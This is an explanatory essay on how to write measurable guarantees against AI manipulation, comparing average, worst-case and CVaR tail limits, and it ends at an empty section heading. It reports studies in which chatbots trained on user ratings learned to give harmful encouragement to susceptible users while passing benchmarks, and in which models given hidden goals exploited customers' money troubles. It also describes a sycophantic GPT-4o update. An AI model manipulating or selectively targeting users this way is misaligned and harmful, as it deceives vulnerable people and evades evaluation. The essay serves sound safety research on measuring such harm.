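# Guarantees against AI manipulation between the average user and the worst case: tail risk, worst-group and relative-influence limits

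## What a guarantee against manipulation measures, and why the average and the maximum both fail

A guarantee against AI manipulation is a promise that an AI system will not push its users towards harmful beliefs or decisions by more than a stated amount. A developer might make such a promise when releasing a chatbot, or a regulator might demand one. The promise must specify the limit, how the push is measured, and whom it covers. Deciding whom to cover is harder than deciding how to measure the push, because the average over all users can stay small while a few people are seriously harmed, and a promise that covers every imaginable person rules out almost any useful reply.

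### Limiting effects instead of tactics

Manipulation usually refers to a method of influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines it as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason, and contrasts it with rational persuasion, which works through facts and sound reasons. A rule against manipulation could therefore forbid certain methods, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. Alternatively, it could limit effects by capping how far users' beliefs may move, whatever the system writes.

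A ban on manipulative tactics does not reliably limit how much a model changes people's beliefs and actions. Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. In the conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was told to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% when it was given only a covert goal. Yet participants' beliefs and actions did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Appeals to fear and guilt even correlated with less belief change, though that finding is exploratory.

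A limit on effects counts honest persuasion towards a harmful belief and ignores manipulative attempts that fail. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists four elements that definitions of manipulation draw on: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A limit on effects deals only with harm, but one can try to measure effects without settling what the system intended.

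### Influence, baseline and quantifier

Take a harmful belief, say that a necessary medicine is poison, and score how strongly a person holds it from 0 to 1. For user *i*, write Y_i(system) for the score after using the AI system and Y_i(baseline) for the score the same person would have had under a stated alternative. The system's *influence* on that user is the difference:

influence_i = Y_i(system) − Y_i(baseline)

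A positive value means movement towards the harmful belief. If someone would have scored 0.30 after reading a leaflet but scores 0.70 after talking to the chatbot, the chatbot's influence on that person is 0.40. No one observes both scores for the same person.

The *baseline* is what the user would otherwise have had: no assistant, a static information card or a trusted reference assistant. The person's belief before the conversation is a weaker choice because, as Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out, people change without anyone manipulating them, and many changes are good, as when the news updates a reader's beliefs. They report that some researchers instead try to estimate how the person would have changed anyway. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, similarly propose bounding how much a user's preferences change relative to a reference policy, a specified alternative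 way for the system to behave.

The choice of baseline affects the measured effect a good deal. In experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group read information cards that favoured one side. The cards were unusually persuasive in the health domain, where the AI's measured effect was smaller than in the other two domains. The researchers suggest that the stronger cards may explain part of the difference. A developer free to choose a slanted baseline could make a system look harmless without changing it.

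A system's influence also varies across its users, and one experiment hints at how wide that distribution may be. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants who talked to a manipulative agent without any warning moved an average of 15.3 points towards its goal on a 0–100 scale, with a standard deviation of 25.0. Some of that spread is noise in how people rated their own beliefs before and after the conversation. Still, because the standard deviation is larger than the mean, the mean poorly describes what happened to most participants.

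A guarantee against manipulation needs a *quantifier*, which states whom it covers. "Influence of at most 0.05" is incomplete without a phrase such as "for the average user", "for every user" or "on average among the most affected 1%".

### Why a limit on the average fails

Suppose a system shifts 2% of its users by 0.40 towards a harmful belief and the other 98% by 0.01. The mean influence is

0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0178

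and the maximum is 0.40. A promise that average influence stays below 0.02 holds for this system. With a million users, it holds while 20,000 people move by two fifths of the scale. A different system that shifted everyone by 0.0178 would have exactly the same mean, and probably nobody would worry about it.

If no one's influence is negative, a limit on the mean also limits how many users can be shifted by a large amount. By Markov's inequality, a standard result in probability, if the mean is at most *m*, the share of users shifted by *t* or more is at most *m*/*t*. For *m* = 0.02 and *t* = 0.40, that allows up to 5% of users, more than twice the share in the example. Negative influence makes the problem worse because it offsets harmful influence in the mean. If the system moved the 98% by 0.01 away from the harmful belief, the mean would be −0.0018, and an evaluator looking only at the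 average would record a small benefit.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that real systems can concentrate their harm in this way. The researchers took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained chatbot model, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, other language models played the users and rated their conversations with the chatbot, and the researchers then trained it towards the well-rated replies and away from the badly rated ones.

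Williams and colleagues tested four settings, including "therapy-talk", in which users discuss a personal problem such as a temptation to abuse drugs. They first made every user "gameable", meaning that the user rewards harmful encouragement. Within a few rounds the model was encouraging drug use, violence and theft. They then made only some users gameable and gave the model notes describing those users as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot and the rest as independent. With just 2% of users gameable, the model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of fading at smaller shares, and it persisted when the notes did not call the gameable users gullible. Gameable users give a thumbs-up to harmful encouragement and the others give one to good advice, so the model earns the most reward by telling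 the two groups apart.

On standard benchmarks for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity, the model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original. This is unsurprising because the benchmark questions lack the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour. A language-model judge could detect the harmful replies in therapy-talk, but only when given conversations like those used in training, which outsiders do not normally have.

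The mitigations did not do much better. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety data into the training data, up to 75% of the total, which improved the benchmark scores but barely reduced the harmful behaviour. They also used another model to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but it backfired in a setting where the chatbot books tickets. The chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead talked users out of booking.

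The experiment involved no real people, its targeting result comes only from therapy-talk, and the researchers scored the model's text rather than its effect on anyone's beliefs. However, harmful behaviour also emerged in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. The work therefore supports the general pattern in the 2%/98% example, but not the specific figure of 0.40.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) adapted three of the settings, made half the users gameable and trained 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models singled out gameable users for harm less than smaller ones did in therapy-talk (a rank correlation with size of −0.84), but more when users asked a general-purpose chatbot for advice (+0.81) or talked politics (+0.72). Most safety benchmarks did not predict these patterns, so finding little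 harm in one setting is weak evidence about another.

Whether harm concentrates on some users seems to depend on what information the model has about them. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, on simulated users, including some "validation-seekers" who wanted only to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They tested it on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members judge who was at fault in a quarrel. When training hid the users' wishes, the model became readier to side with everyone. Its rate of endorsing people who were at fault rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of validation-seekers. Asking for honesty gave no measurable protection. When training stated the users' wishes, the model became readier to side mainly with the validation-seekers. A limit on average harm partly constrains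 the first pattern but does very little to constrain the second, and people writing a guarantee in advance cannot assume which pattern will occur.

Models can target vulnerable users without special training. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, recorded which of two options each of 15 models recommended to a customer, then gave the model a hidden instruction to promote the other. In one case, an airline customer who mentioned being short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The assistant recommended the refund in all 20 trials without the instruction, but once instructed it recommended the voucher and cited the customer's tight finances as the reason. Twelve of the 15 models used customers' distress or money troubles in this way. Among the nine open-source models, a plainly worded instruction raised such exploitation by 10.4 percentage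 points more for customers who said money was tight than for matched customers who said it was not. But GPT-6.1-sol promoted the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of replies, and customers who said they knew little fared slightly better than those who claimed knowledge.

Aggregate testing has failed for at least one deployed product. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, whose training included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that most offline evaluations looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The company began withdrawing it within days because it validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The case shows that a harmful model can have favourable averages. OpenAI gave no breakdown of harm by user, so we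 don't know whether a minority bore most of the damage.

The groups at issue may be very small. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found signs of severe user vulnerability in about one in 300. Fewer than one in 1,000 showed severe potential for distorting the user's picture of reality. These figures describe risk in a conversation, not measured influence on a person, but they give a sense of scale. If a system moved one user in 300 across the entire 0 to 1 scale and had no effect on anyone else, the mean shift would be 0.0033. User ratings might not reveal the problem either, since users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for such distortion.

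### Why a limit for every conceivable user fails

A guarantee could instead promise that influence stays small for everyone, but much depends on who "everyone" includes. Among the actual users in the example, the maximum influence is 0.40. That number is informative, but a single person can determine it, and testing a sample of users cannot rule out that someone outside the sample was influenced more.

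A developer might try to avoid this problem by covering every *conceivable* user, so that it no longer matters who uses the assistant. But one user might distrust the assistant so much that they believe the opposite of what it says. If it truthfully says that a medicine is safe, this person moves towards thinking it is poison. A credulous person moves the same way if the assistant says the medicine is dangerous. Both users are plausible, and the assistant can't call the medicine either safe or dangerous without misleading one of them.

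The general argument applies elementary probability to manipulation and is not a published theorem about AI systems. For a given question, let P be the probability distribution over the system's possible replies and Q the distribution over the baseline's, counting silence as a reply. Let A be the set of replies that are more probable under P than under Q. Suppose a user completely adopts the harmful belief after any reply in A and completely rejects it after any other reply. The expected influence on this user is P(A) − Q(A), which is above zero whenever P and Q differ.

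A limit of zero for every conceivable user therefore forces the system to answer exactly as the baseline does. The system must stay silent if the baseline is silence, or always print the same card if the baseline is a fixed card. Allowing a little influence hardly helps, because under a limit of 0.05 the system must still print the card word for word at least 95% of the time. An ordinary chatbot almost never does this, so the tightest true bound for it is close to 1, the top of the scale, and rules out almost nothing. An informative reference assistant makes a better baseline, but the system can then do little except imitate it.

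Privacy research met a similar obstacle. The statistician Tore Dalenius proposed in 1977 that a statistical database should reveal nothing about an individual that one could not learn without it. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, proved that no useful database can meet a natural version of this goal, because of what an adversary may already know. For example, someone who knows only that a certain woman is two inches shorter than the national average learns her height when the database reveals that average. Outside knowledge creates the same problem for privacy that unusual reactions create for manipulation. If a definition allows for every possible kind of knowledge or reaction, any useful output will violate it in at least one case.

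Carroll, Foote and colleagues found a related dilemma in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They compared eight definitions of what it means for an AI to serve a person whose preferences it can influence. Each definition either permitted influence that seems undesirable or was so cautious that, in many settings, the only optimal behaviour was to do nothing.

### Three tests for the limits in between

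A usable guarantee has to lie between the average and the maximum. It can limit the average influence on the most affected users or on the worst-off of several named groups, or it can cap how much more likely any reply becomes than it would be under a reference. Each proposal has to pass the same three tests.

A guarantee must be *checkable*, meaning that someone can confirm it from data, access to the model or knowledge of how the developer built the system, under openly stated assumptions. A limit on average influence is checkable because an experimenter can randomly assign people to the system or the baseline and estimate the average influence from the difference between the two groups' average scores.

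A guarantee must not be *vacuous*, meaning true but no tighter than what was already known. A guarantee that covers every conceivable user is vacuous for any system that gives people much more information than its baseline does.

The guarantee must also be *protective* of the most susceptible users, those on whom the same behaviour has an unusually large harmful influence, even when nobody can identify them in advance. For example, a protective limit can reject the 2%/98% system and still accept one that shifts everybody by 0.0178.

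## Limiting the average effect on the most affected share of users

A guarantee can average over only the most affected users, so that low influence on everyone else does not hide harm to a small group. Finance uses such a measure for investment losses, called *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) or expected shortfall. With losses replaced by the influence on each user, a guarantee might state that average influence among the most affected 1% of users is at most 0.05. The theorems about CVaR come from finance and statistics, but mathematically they also apply to manipulation, since they require only a number for each case and a distribution of those numbers.

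### From a threshold to an average

CVaR builds on a simpler measure, *value-at-risk* (VaR), which is a quantile. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) defines VaR as the lowest amount such that, with a given probability (commonly 90%, 95% or 99%), the loss will not exceed it. CVaR is the average of the losses beyond that amount. If α is the share of users in the tail, a probability of 95% corresponds to α = 0.05.

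Their main result is a formula that gives CVaR without first finding the VaR:

CVaR_α = min over t of { t + (1/α) · E[(X − t)₊] }

Here X is the influence on a randomly chosen user and t is a trial threshold. The term (X − t)₊ is the amount by which the influence on a user exceeds t, or zero if it doesn't. E averages this excess over all users, and dividing by α converts it into an average over the tail. A small increase in t raises the first term by the same amount and lowers the second by that amount times the share of users above t, divided by α. The sum therefore falls as long as more than a share α of users are above t, and it is smallest when t is the VaR.

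The earlier system moves 2% of users by 0.40 and the other 98% by 0.01. With α = 0.05, a threshold of 0 gives 0.356, a threshold of 0.40 gives 0.40, and a threshold of 0.01 gives the minimum, 0.166. Direct calculation gives the same value, since the most affected 5% are the 2% who moved by 0.40 and another 3% who moved by 0.01, and their average is (0.02 × 0.40 + 0.03 × 0.01)/0.05 = 0.166.

Because the 98% are all tied at 0.01, averaging everyone at or above the VaR would include the whole population and give 0.0178. The definition in *Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) avoids this by counting only as many of the tied cases as are needed to fill the tail.

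| Share in the tail (α) | VaR | CVaR | CVaR if everyone moves by 0.0178 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.0178 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.0178 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.166 | 0.0178 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.088 | 0.0178 |
| 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.049 | 0.0178 |
| 1 (everyone) | – | 0.0178 | 0.0178 |

With CVaR limited to 0.05 at α = 0.05, the system that concentrates its harm fails and the one that spreads it evenly passes, although their means are identical. Benefits to other users reduce CVaR only if those users fall inside the tail. If the other 98% of users move 0.01 away from the harmful belief, the mean turns negative, but CVaR is still 0.40 at α = 0.02 and 0.154 at α = 0.05.

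### Why a quantile is not enough

At the 5% level, the VaR of this system is 0.01, and it would still be 0.01 if the 2% had moved across the entire scale. Acerbi and Tasche note that VaR gives the minimum loss in the worst cases and does not reflect how serious the losses beyond that point are. VaR can also jump as α changes. In the example it falls from 0.40 to 0.01 when α reaches 2%, so a developer could pass a test by changing the level slightly. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, the companion paper to *Expected Shortfall*, shows that CVaR changes smoothly with α for any distribution.

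VaR can also be zero for each part of a product but large for the whole, so testing the parts separately can miss the effect. Suppose an assistant's health advice moves 3% of users by 0.40, its financial advice moves a different 3% by 0.40, and nobody else moves. At the 5% level, each feature has a VaR of zero, but together they move 6% of users, so their combined VaR is 0.40. CVaR avoids this problem because the CVaR of a sum is at most the sum of the CVaRs. In this example, each feature has a CVaR of 0.24, and their combined CVaR is 0.40, which is less than the sum of 0.48.

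Machine learning researchers have tried quantile guarantees, which hold for most cases. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to withstand most small changes to an image instead of all, since training against the worst possible change tends to reduce accuracy on unaltered images. With a tolerance of 1%, their criterion disregards the worst 1% of changes, however large the errors they cause. Quantiles are hard to optimise, so they minimised CVaR, the tightest convex upper bound on the quantile.

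On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, their classifier withstood at least 99% of random changes for 88.6% of the images, more than any rival method. But when an attacker searched for the most damaging change, it classified only 0.7% of images correctly, compared with 50% for the best classifier trained against such attacks. The tail here consists of changes to an image, not people. Still, a deliberate search easily found failures that random testing rarely produced, even though the training had minimised CVaR.

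### Covering groups that nobody has named

CVaR at level α also equals the highest average in any subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the whole, which makes it attractive for protecting people. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) states this result, which comes from earlier work on risk. *Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2022) uses the same interpretation for the effects of a policy on individuals.

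A limit on the average effect on the most affected share α of users also limits the average effect on every group that contains at least that share. Removing a group's least affected members until it contains exactly a share α of users cannot lower its average, and replacing members with more affected people from outside the group cannot lower it either. Repeating these replacements leaves the most affected share α, so no group of at least that size has a higher average.

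A limit of 0.05 at α = 0.01 therefore covers recently bereaved people, lonely teenagers and people in debt, if each group makes up at least 1% of users. It also covers any other group of that size, including those defined by combinations of traits that nobody thought to list. *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) uses this property to bound the loss of the worst-off group when the data contain no group labels and only the smallest group's share is known. The use of CVaR as a standard of fairness goes back at least to Williamson and Menon (2019), whom *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) credits with the idea.

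Groups that make up less than a share α of users get weaker protection. If no influence is negative and CVaR at level α is at most c, the average influence on a group with a smaller share s can be as high as αc/s. Under the limit just described, the average for a group making up 0.1% of users could be as high as 0.50.

### How much harm the limit still allows

The same arithmetic shows how many people can suffer the worst possible outcome. Let H be full harm, meaning the largest influence the scale allows, and suppose again that no influence is negative. The most affected share α of users have an average influence of at most c, so their influence, spread over the whole population, comes to at most αc per user. Each fully harmed user contributes H. The share of users who are fully harmed is therefore at most

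αc / H

provided that c is smaller than H. The bound is exact, since a system that fully harms this share and leaves everybody else alone meets the limit. With α = 0.01, c = 0.05 and H = 1, it comes to 0.05% of users. In a service with a billion users, 500,000 people could be moved from complete rejection of a harmful belief to complete acceptance while the guarantee remained true.

Replacing H with a smaller shift t gives the largest share of users who can move by t or more. For t = 0.40, that share is 0.125%, while a limit of 0.02 on the mean allows 5%.

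A limit on the mean would have to be 0.0005 to restrict full harm as tightly, and it would then rule out a system that moved everybody by a trivial 0.001. The CVaR limit allows mild, widespread influence but tightly restricts severe influence, which is probably what most people want from a guarantee. Because it also allows a system to move everyone by 0.05, c has to be a shift that would be acceptable across the whole population.

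The formula fails if the tail contains people who benefited, because their negative influence offsets additional harm to others in the average. An evaluator can prevent this by counting negative influence as zero.

### Why an optimising system may use up the allowance

Finance gives some reason to worry that a system would harm exactly the number of people that the limit permits. Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, studied traders who care little about how large an extreme loss is, for instance because they can lose no more than their job. They proved that in many standard market models, a CVaR limit does not reduce such a trader's best achievable expected utility. The proof uses a payoff with two values: an enormous loss on a share of outcomes smaller than the tail, and a gain on all the others. The gains in the rest of the tail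 keep the tail's average within the limit.

A VaR limit can make large losses larger than they would be with no limit. Armstrong and Brigo describe earlier research in which traders with ordinary preferences, when subject to a VaR limit, reduced their losses in some outcomes by accepting bigger ones in the outcomes that were already the worst.

The result about CVaR only partly applies to manipulation. A follow-up paper, *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (2019), traces the failure to a trader's ability to scale up a position without limit. A trader who finds a position with a chance of profit, no cost and no measured risk can make it a thousand times larger, and the measured risk stays at or below zero. Influence on a scale from 0 to 1 can't grow like that, so the damage can't exceed αc/H. But the incentive to use the whole allowance may well remain.

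A limit of c on the average effect over the most affected share α of users still allows a system to fully harm a few people, but whether it would do so depends on what its training rewards. If reward rises in proportion to influence, the system does better by moving everyone by c, which produces 1/α times as much total influence as fully harming the permitted few. Concentrating harm works better when the reward arrives only after a large shift, as with a purchase, or when only a few people respond to manipulation at all, as with the simulated users of Williams and colleagues. Williams and colleagues add that feedback from paid annotators leaves less room for such targeting, because the model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate it, whereas a conversation with a user contains many clues about that user.

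Armstrong and Brigo recommend limits based on a penalty that grows faster than the loss, which remain effective in any market without true arbitrage. A simple counterpart for manipulation would be to cap the average *squared* influence. The system that harms 2% of users scores 0.0033 on this measure and the one with an even effect scores 0.0003, so a cap of 0.001 would rule out the first and allow the second. But on a bounded scale that cap would still let 0.1% of users be fully harmed, twice as many as the CVaR limit in the example allows. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (2020) instead proposes imposing the VaR or CVaR limit continually throughout the trading period, rather than once at the start. The nearest equivalent for an AI system would be to keep measuring its effect on the most affected users after release, but it is unclear how much of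 the financial result would still apply.

### Choosing the share

The choice of α determines much of what the guarantee means. CVaR equals the mean at α = 1 and approaches the maximum as α shrinks towards zero, so a limit set near either end of the range has the same problems as a limit on the average or the worst case. The system that harms 2% of users fails a limit of 0.05 at α = 0.10 but passes at α = 0.20, where its CVaR is 0.049. Finance customarily uses levels of 10%, 5% and 1%, but there is no special reason to use them here.

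Li and colleagues suggest several ways to justify a value of α, such as deciding from first principles how small a group deserves protection, or using a known group as a proxy. In data on warfarin, a blood-thinning drug whose correct dose varies between patients, they wanted good predictions for patients aged 50 or over of every race. The smallest of these groups made up 5% of the data, so they set α to 5%, which also covers every other group of that size.

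They also propose the reverse calculation, in which an evaluator fixes the highest acceptable average and reports the smallest α at which the system meets it. If the acceptable average is 0.05, the system that harms 2% of users gets a value of 19.5%, so the guarantee covers only groups that make up at least about a fifth of all users. The system that moves everyone by 0.0178 meets the limit at every α. With this number, developers don't have to defend a particular α, and readers can see when a guarantee is weak.

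For manipulation, a natural way to start choosing α is from the size of the vulnerable population. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300. If the same proportion held for people, which their data can't establish, a guarantee with α = 0.01 and c = 0.05 would allow this group an average influence of up to 0.15, three times the stated limit. Setting α to 1/300 would limit the group's average to 0.05.

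A regulator could also first choose the maximum number of fully harmed users and then set α and c to match. To allow at most 1,000 in a billion, αc/H must be no more than one in a million, for example α = 0.0001 and c = 0.01 when H = 1. Because the formula limits the share of users, the permitted number grows with the service, and a limit that seemed strict for a pilot may seem lax for a product used worldwide. With a very small α, estimating the tail requires far more test users.

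### A tail over prompts is not a tail over people

Researchers have begun to apply CVaR to language models. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three language models, two of them also under test, scored each reply for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims, with the name of the model that wrote it hidden. The paper combine​s the four scores into one measure of harm per prompt, then reports each model's mean and its average over the worst 5% of prompts, about 45 of them.

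The researchers put the combined score on a logarithmic scale because, on the original scale from 0 to 1, the tail average was above 0.96 for ten of the 11 models, which left little to distinguish them. On the logarithmic scale, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest tail average, 1.69, and Llama 3.1 405B the highest, 8.40. The ranking was almost the same whichever judge they left out, and 80% of pairs of models differed by more than sampling noise would explain.

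Abhishek and colleagues conclude that averages conceal rare, severe failures, and report that models with similar means can differ more than twofold in the tail. Their main results give this limited support, since no pair of models with similar means differs twofold in the overall results. Ranking the models by mean gives the same order as ranking them by tail average, except that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap places. Their means are 0.46 and 0.45, and their tail averages differ only slightly, at 3.50 and 3.78. For comparing these models on these prompts, the mean would have worked nearly as well as the tail average.

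More importantly for manipulation, the tail in *SHARP* consists of prompts rather than users. For example, every user might ask each of 100 prompts in a separate trial, with each reply moving the same 2% of users by 0.40 and the rest by 0.01. The average influence would then be 0.0178 for every prompt, and therefore for the worst 5% of prompts, but 0.40 for the most affected 2% of users. A low average over the worst prompts can thus occur alongside severe harm to a minority, and a high one may come from questions that hardly anyone asks. Abhishek and colleagues state that their framework does not estimate real-world harm or provide guarantees about populations.

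Other evaluations measure different tails. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the probability that a model produces a harmful output. The same prompt can get a harmless reply one time and a dangerous one the next, which *SHARP* would miss because it sampled only one reply per prompt. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) comes closer to a tail over people by rating how likely a reply is to harm a particular user. Its seven-point scale gives the top rating to advising someone with no income to take on major debt, and a middling one to generic advice that ignores the user's constraints. But these ratings only predict harm. CVaR over people requires the influence on each person, and nobody can observe what the same person would have believed under the baseline.

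## Why an experiment does not reveal who was most affected

With enough participants, a randomised experiment can measure a system's average influence as precisely as needed. Even then, it cannot show how that influence varies between individuals, because the same data fit many different distributions of individual influence. Anyone who wants to verify a limit on influence over the most affected 1% of users must therefore add assumptions or accept a range of possible values.

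### One outcome per person

Nobody can observe one person's outcome both with and without a treatment, which *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) calls the "fundamental problem of causal inference". Random assignment still lets an experiment estimate the average influence, because the average of the differences between two outcomes equals the difference between their averages. It does not identify the most affected users, because that requires both outcomes from each person.

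Suppose that 30% of people hold a harmful belief after the baseline and 35% hold it after using the AI. Some people may be *newly convinced*, meaning that they hold the belief only if they use the AI. Others may be *talked out* of it, meaning that they hold it only under the baseline. The experiment shows that the newly convinced outnumber the others by 5% of all users, but it does not show the size of either group. Every row of this table produces the same 30% and 35%:

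| Newly convinced | Talked out | Believe either way | Disbelieve either way | CVaR at α = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 30% | 65% | 0.25 |
| 10% | 5% | 25% | 60% | 0.50 |
| 20% | 15% | 15% | 50% | 1 |
| 35% | 30% | 0% | 35% | 1 |

The AI newly convinced at least 5% of users, because the share who hold the belief rises from 30% without the AI to 35% with it. It newly convinced at most 35%, because no more than that hold the belief after using it. A larger experiment would measure the 30% and 35% more precisely but would not narrow this range.

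*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) gives an example with two groups of patients. In both groups, 60% survive with the treatment and 40% survive without it. In one group, the treatment saves 20% and harms nobody. In the other, it saves 50% and kills 30% who would otherwise have lived.

### The range for the share harmed

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derived the tightest possible range for the share of people harmed by a change, given what the experimenters recorded about them beforehand. The main results concern yes-or-no outcomes such as finding a job, and they apply to a yes-or-no belief by substitution. Among users with traits x, let p₀(x) be the share who hold the belief after the baseline and p₁(x) the share who hold it after using the AI. With E denoting the average over all users, the share of newly convinced users is

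at least E[max{p₁(x) − p₀(x), 0}] and at most E[min{p₁(x), 1 − p₀(x)}].

Recording users' traits can narrow the range. Suppose the belief is that a medicine is poison, and half of all users have never taken it. In that half, nobody holds the belief after the baseline and 20% hold it after using the AI. In the other half, 60% hold it after the baseline and 50% after using the AI. The overall figures are still 30% and 35%, but the newly convinced must now be between 10% and 30% of users, instead of between 5% and 35%.

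Among people who have never taken the medicine, exactly 20% are newly convinced, since none of them would have held the belief otherwise. Kallus proves that the data alone give an exact answer for the whole population only if, in practically every group of people with the same traits, at least one of the two conditions gives everyone the same outcome. That is very unlikely for beliefs.

Extra assumptions can produce an exact figure. One such assumption, *monotonicity*, is that the AI never talked anyone out of the belief. If that were true, the newly convinced would be exactly 5% of users. *A General Framework for Identifying the Joint Potential Outcome Distribution* (2026) generalises this idea and proves which assumptions that rule out certain combinations of outcomes are enough to determine the full distribution. But an ordinary chatbot probably corrects some people's mistakes while misleading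 others. In the example, the fall from 60% to 50% shows that monotonicity is false.

*Identification and Estimation of Joint Potential Outcome Distributions from a Single Study* (Shahn and Madigan, 2025) relies on a trait that affects people's outcomes without the treatment but does not otherwise change how the treatment affects them. If having taken the medicine is such a trait, then the AI convinces 20% of would-be disbelievers in both halves of the population, or 14% of all users. This assumption is risky when studying manipulation because a trait such as loneliness could affect both what people already believe and how easily a chatbot sways them.

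### Averages by trait can expose a system but not clear it

In *Treatment Effect Risk*, Kallus proves a related result for CVaR. The paper measures benefits, so the people who fare worst are in the lower tail. Restated for harm in the upper tail, the theorem is:

CVaR_α(influence on each person) ≥ CVaR_α(average influence on people with the same traits)

The left side is the highest average in any group that contains a share α of users. The right side considers only groups defined by recorded traits, so it cannot be higher. The two sides are equal if everyone with the same traits responds identically. The averages alone are consistent with this case, so they cannot yield a better lower bound.

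The earlier system moves 2% of users by 0.40 and the rest by 0.01. If the evaluators record only age and sex, and neither is related to susceptibility, every group has an average of 0.0178. So does the tail calculated from these averages, although the most affected 2% move by 0.40. If the evaluators also record loneliness, and the most affected 2% are all among the loneliest tenth of users, that tenth has an average of 0.088. This is enough to show that the system breaks a limit of 0.05 at α = 0.02, but it is still far below 0.40.

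Kallus applies the method to a large French experiment on job counselling. Switching from privately run to publicly run counselling would have raised the share of people who found work within six months by an estimated 1.22 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.35 to 2.8. With a long list of traits, including education, experience and region, the analysis found that some group containing 56% of the population would do worse on average. With only four traits (age, dropping out of high school, African origin and living in the Paris region), the same data showed no significant risk. A developer that records little about its users could likewise find no significant risk and report this in good faith.

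### The variation that traits leave unexplained

To clear a system, an evaluator needs an upper bound on the true tail. This requires a limit on how much influence varies among people with the same traits, and Kallus uses a simple model to show why an experiment cannot supply one. In the model, scores with the treatment and scores without it each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and ρ is the correlation between the same person's two scores. In terms of harm, the average influence on the most affected tenth is

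CVaR at α = 0.10 = average influence + 1.75 × √(2 − 2ρ)

The experiment reveals both distributions but nothing about ρ, so its data would look the same whatever the value of ρ. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 instead, and the average influence is 0.02. If ρ = 1, everyone moves by 0.02. The most affected tenth move by an average of 0.10 if ρ = 0.9, 0.27 if ρ = 0 and 0.37 if ρ = −1.

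Comparing the most convinced tenth of AI users with the most convinced tenth of baseline users does not help, because the people who end up most convinced need not be those whom the AI moved furthest. The difference between the two groups is 0.02 for every value of ρ. A difference in the spread of scores is more informative, since it implies that the AI affects people differently. *An appraisal of the SDIR as an estimate of true individual differences* describes how exercise researchers use such differences to estimate how much people vary in their response to training, and sets out the assumptions this requires. Equal spreads do not rule out varying effects, however, because the spreads in Kallus's model are equal for every value of ρ.

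Kallus therefore derives upper bounds that depend on an assumed limit. If nobody's influence exceeds the average for people with the same traits by more than *b*, the true tail is at most *b* above the tail calculated from those averages. A small *b* is hard to justify, since one unusual person is enough to break it. Other bounds use the leftover standard deviation, meaning the standard deviation of influence among people with the same traits. The simplest is

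true tail − tail from trait averages ≤ (1/2α) × average leftover standard deviation

For α = 0.01 and a leftover standard deviation of 0.1, the right side is 0.1/0.02 = 5. No one can move by more than 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the bound adds no information.

Kallus also proves a sharper bound. When every group has the same average and the same leftover standard deviation σ, it simplifies to a gap of σ√((1 − α)/α), which is 0.995 for the same numbers. This is hardly more useful, but it is not too pessimistic, because a gap that large is possible. If 1% of users move by 0.995 more than the average, which is almost the entire scale, and everyone else moves by 0.01 less, the standard deviation is only 0.1.

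Reducing the sharper gap to 0.05 at α = 0.01 would require a leftover standard deviation of about 0.005. If scores under each condition have a standard deviation of 0.1 among people with the same traits, this requires assuming that the two scores have a correlation above 0.998 among those people, which no ordinary trial can check. A larger tail is easier to bound, but even at α = 0.10, a leftover standard deviation of 0.1 allows a gap of 0.30.

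### Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments

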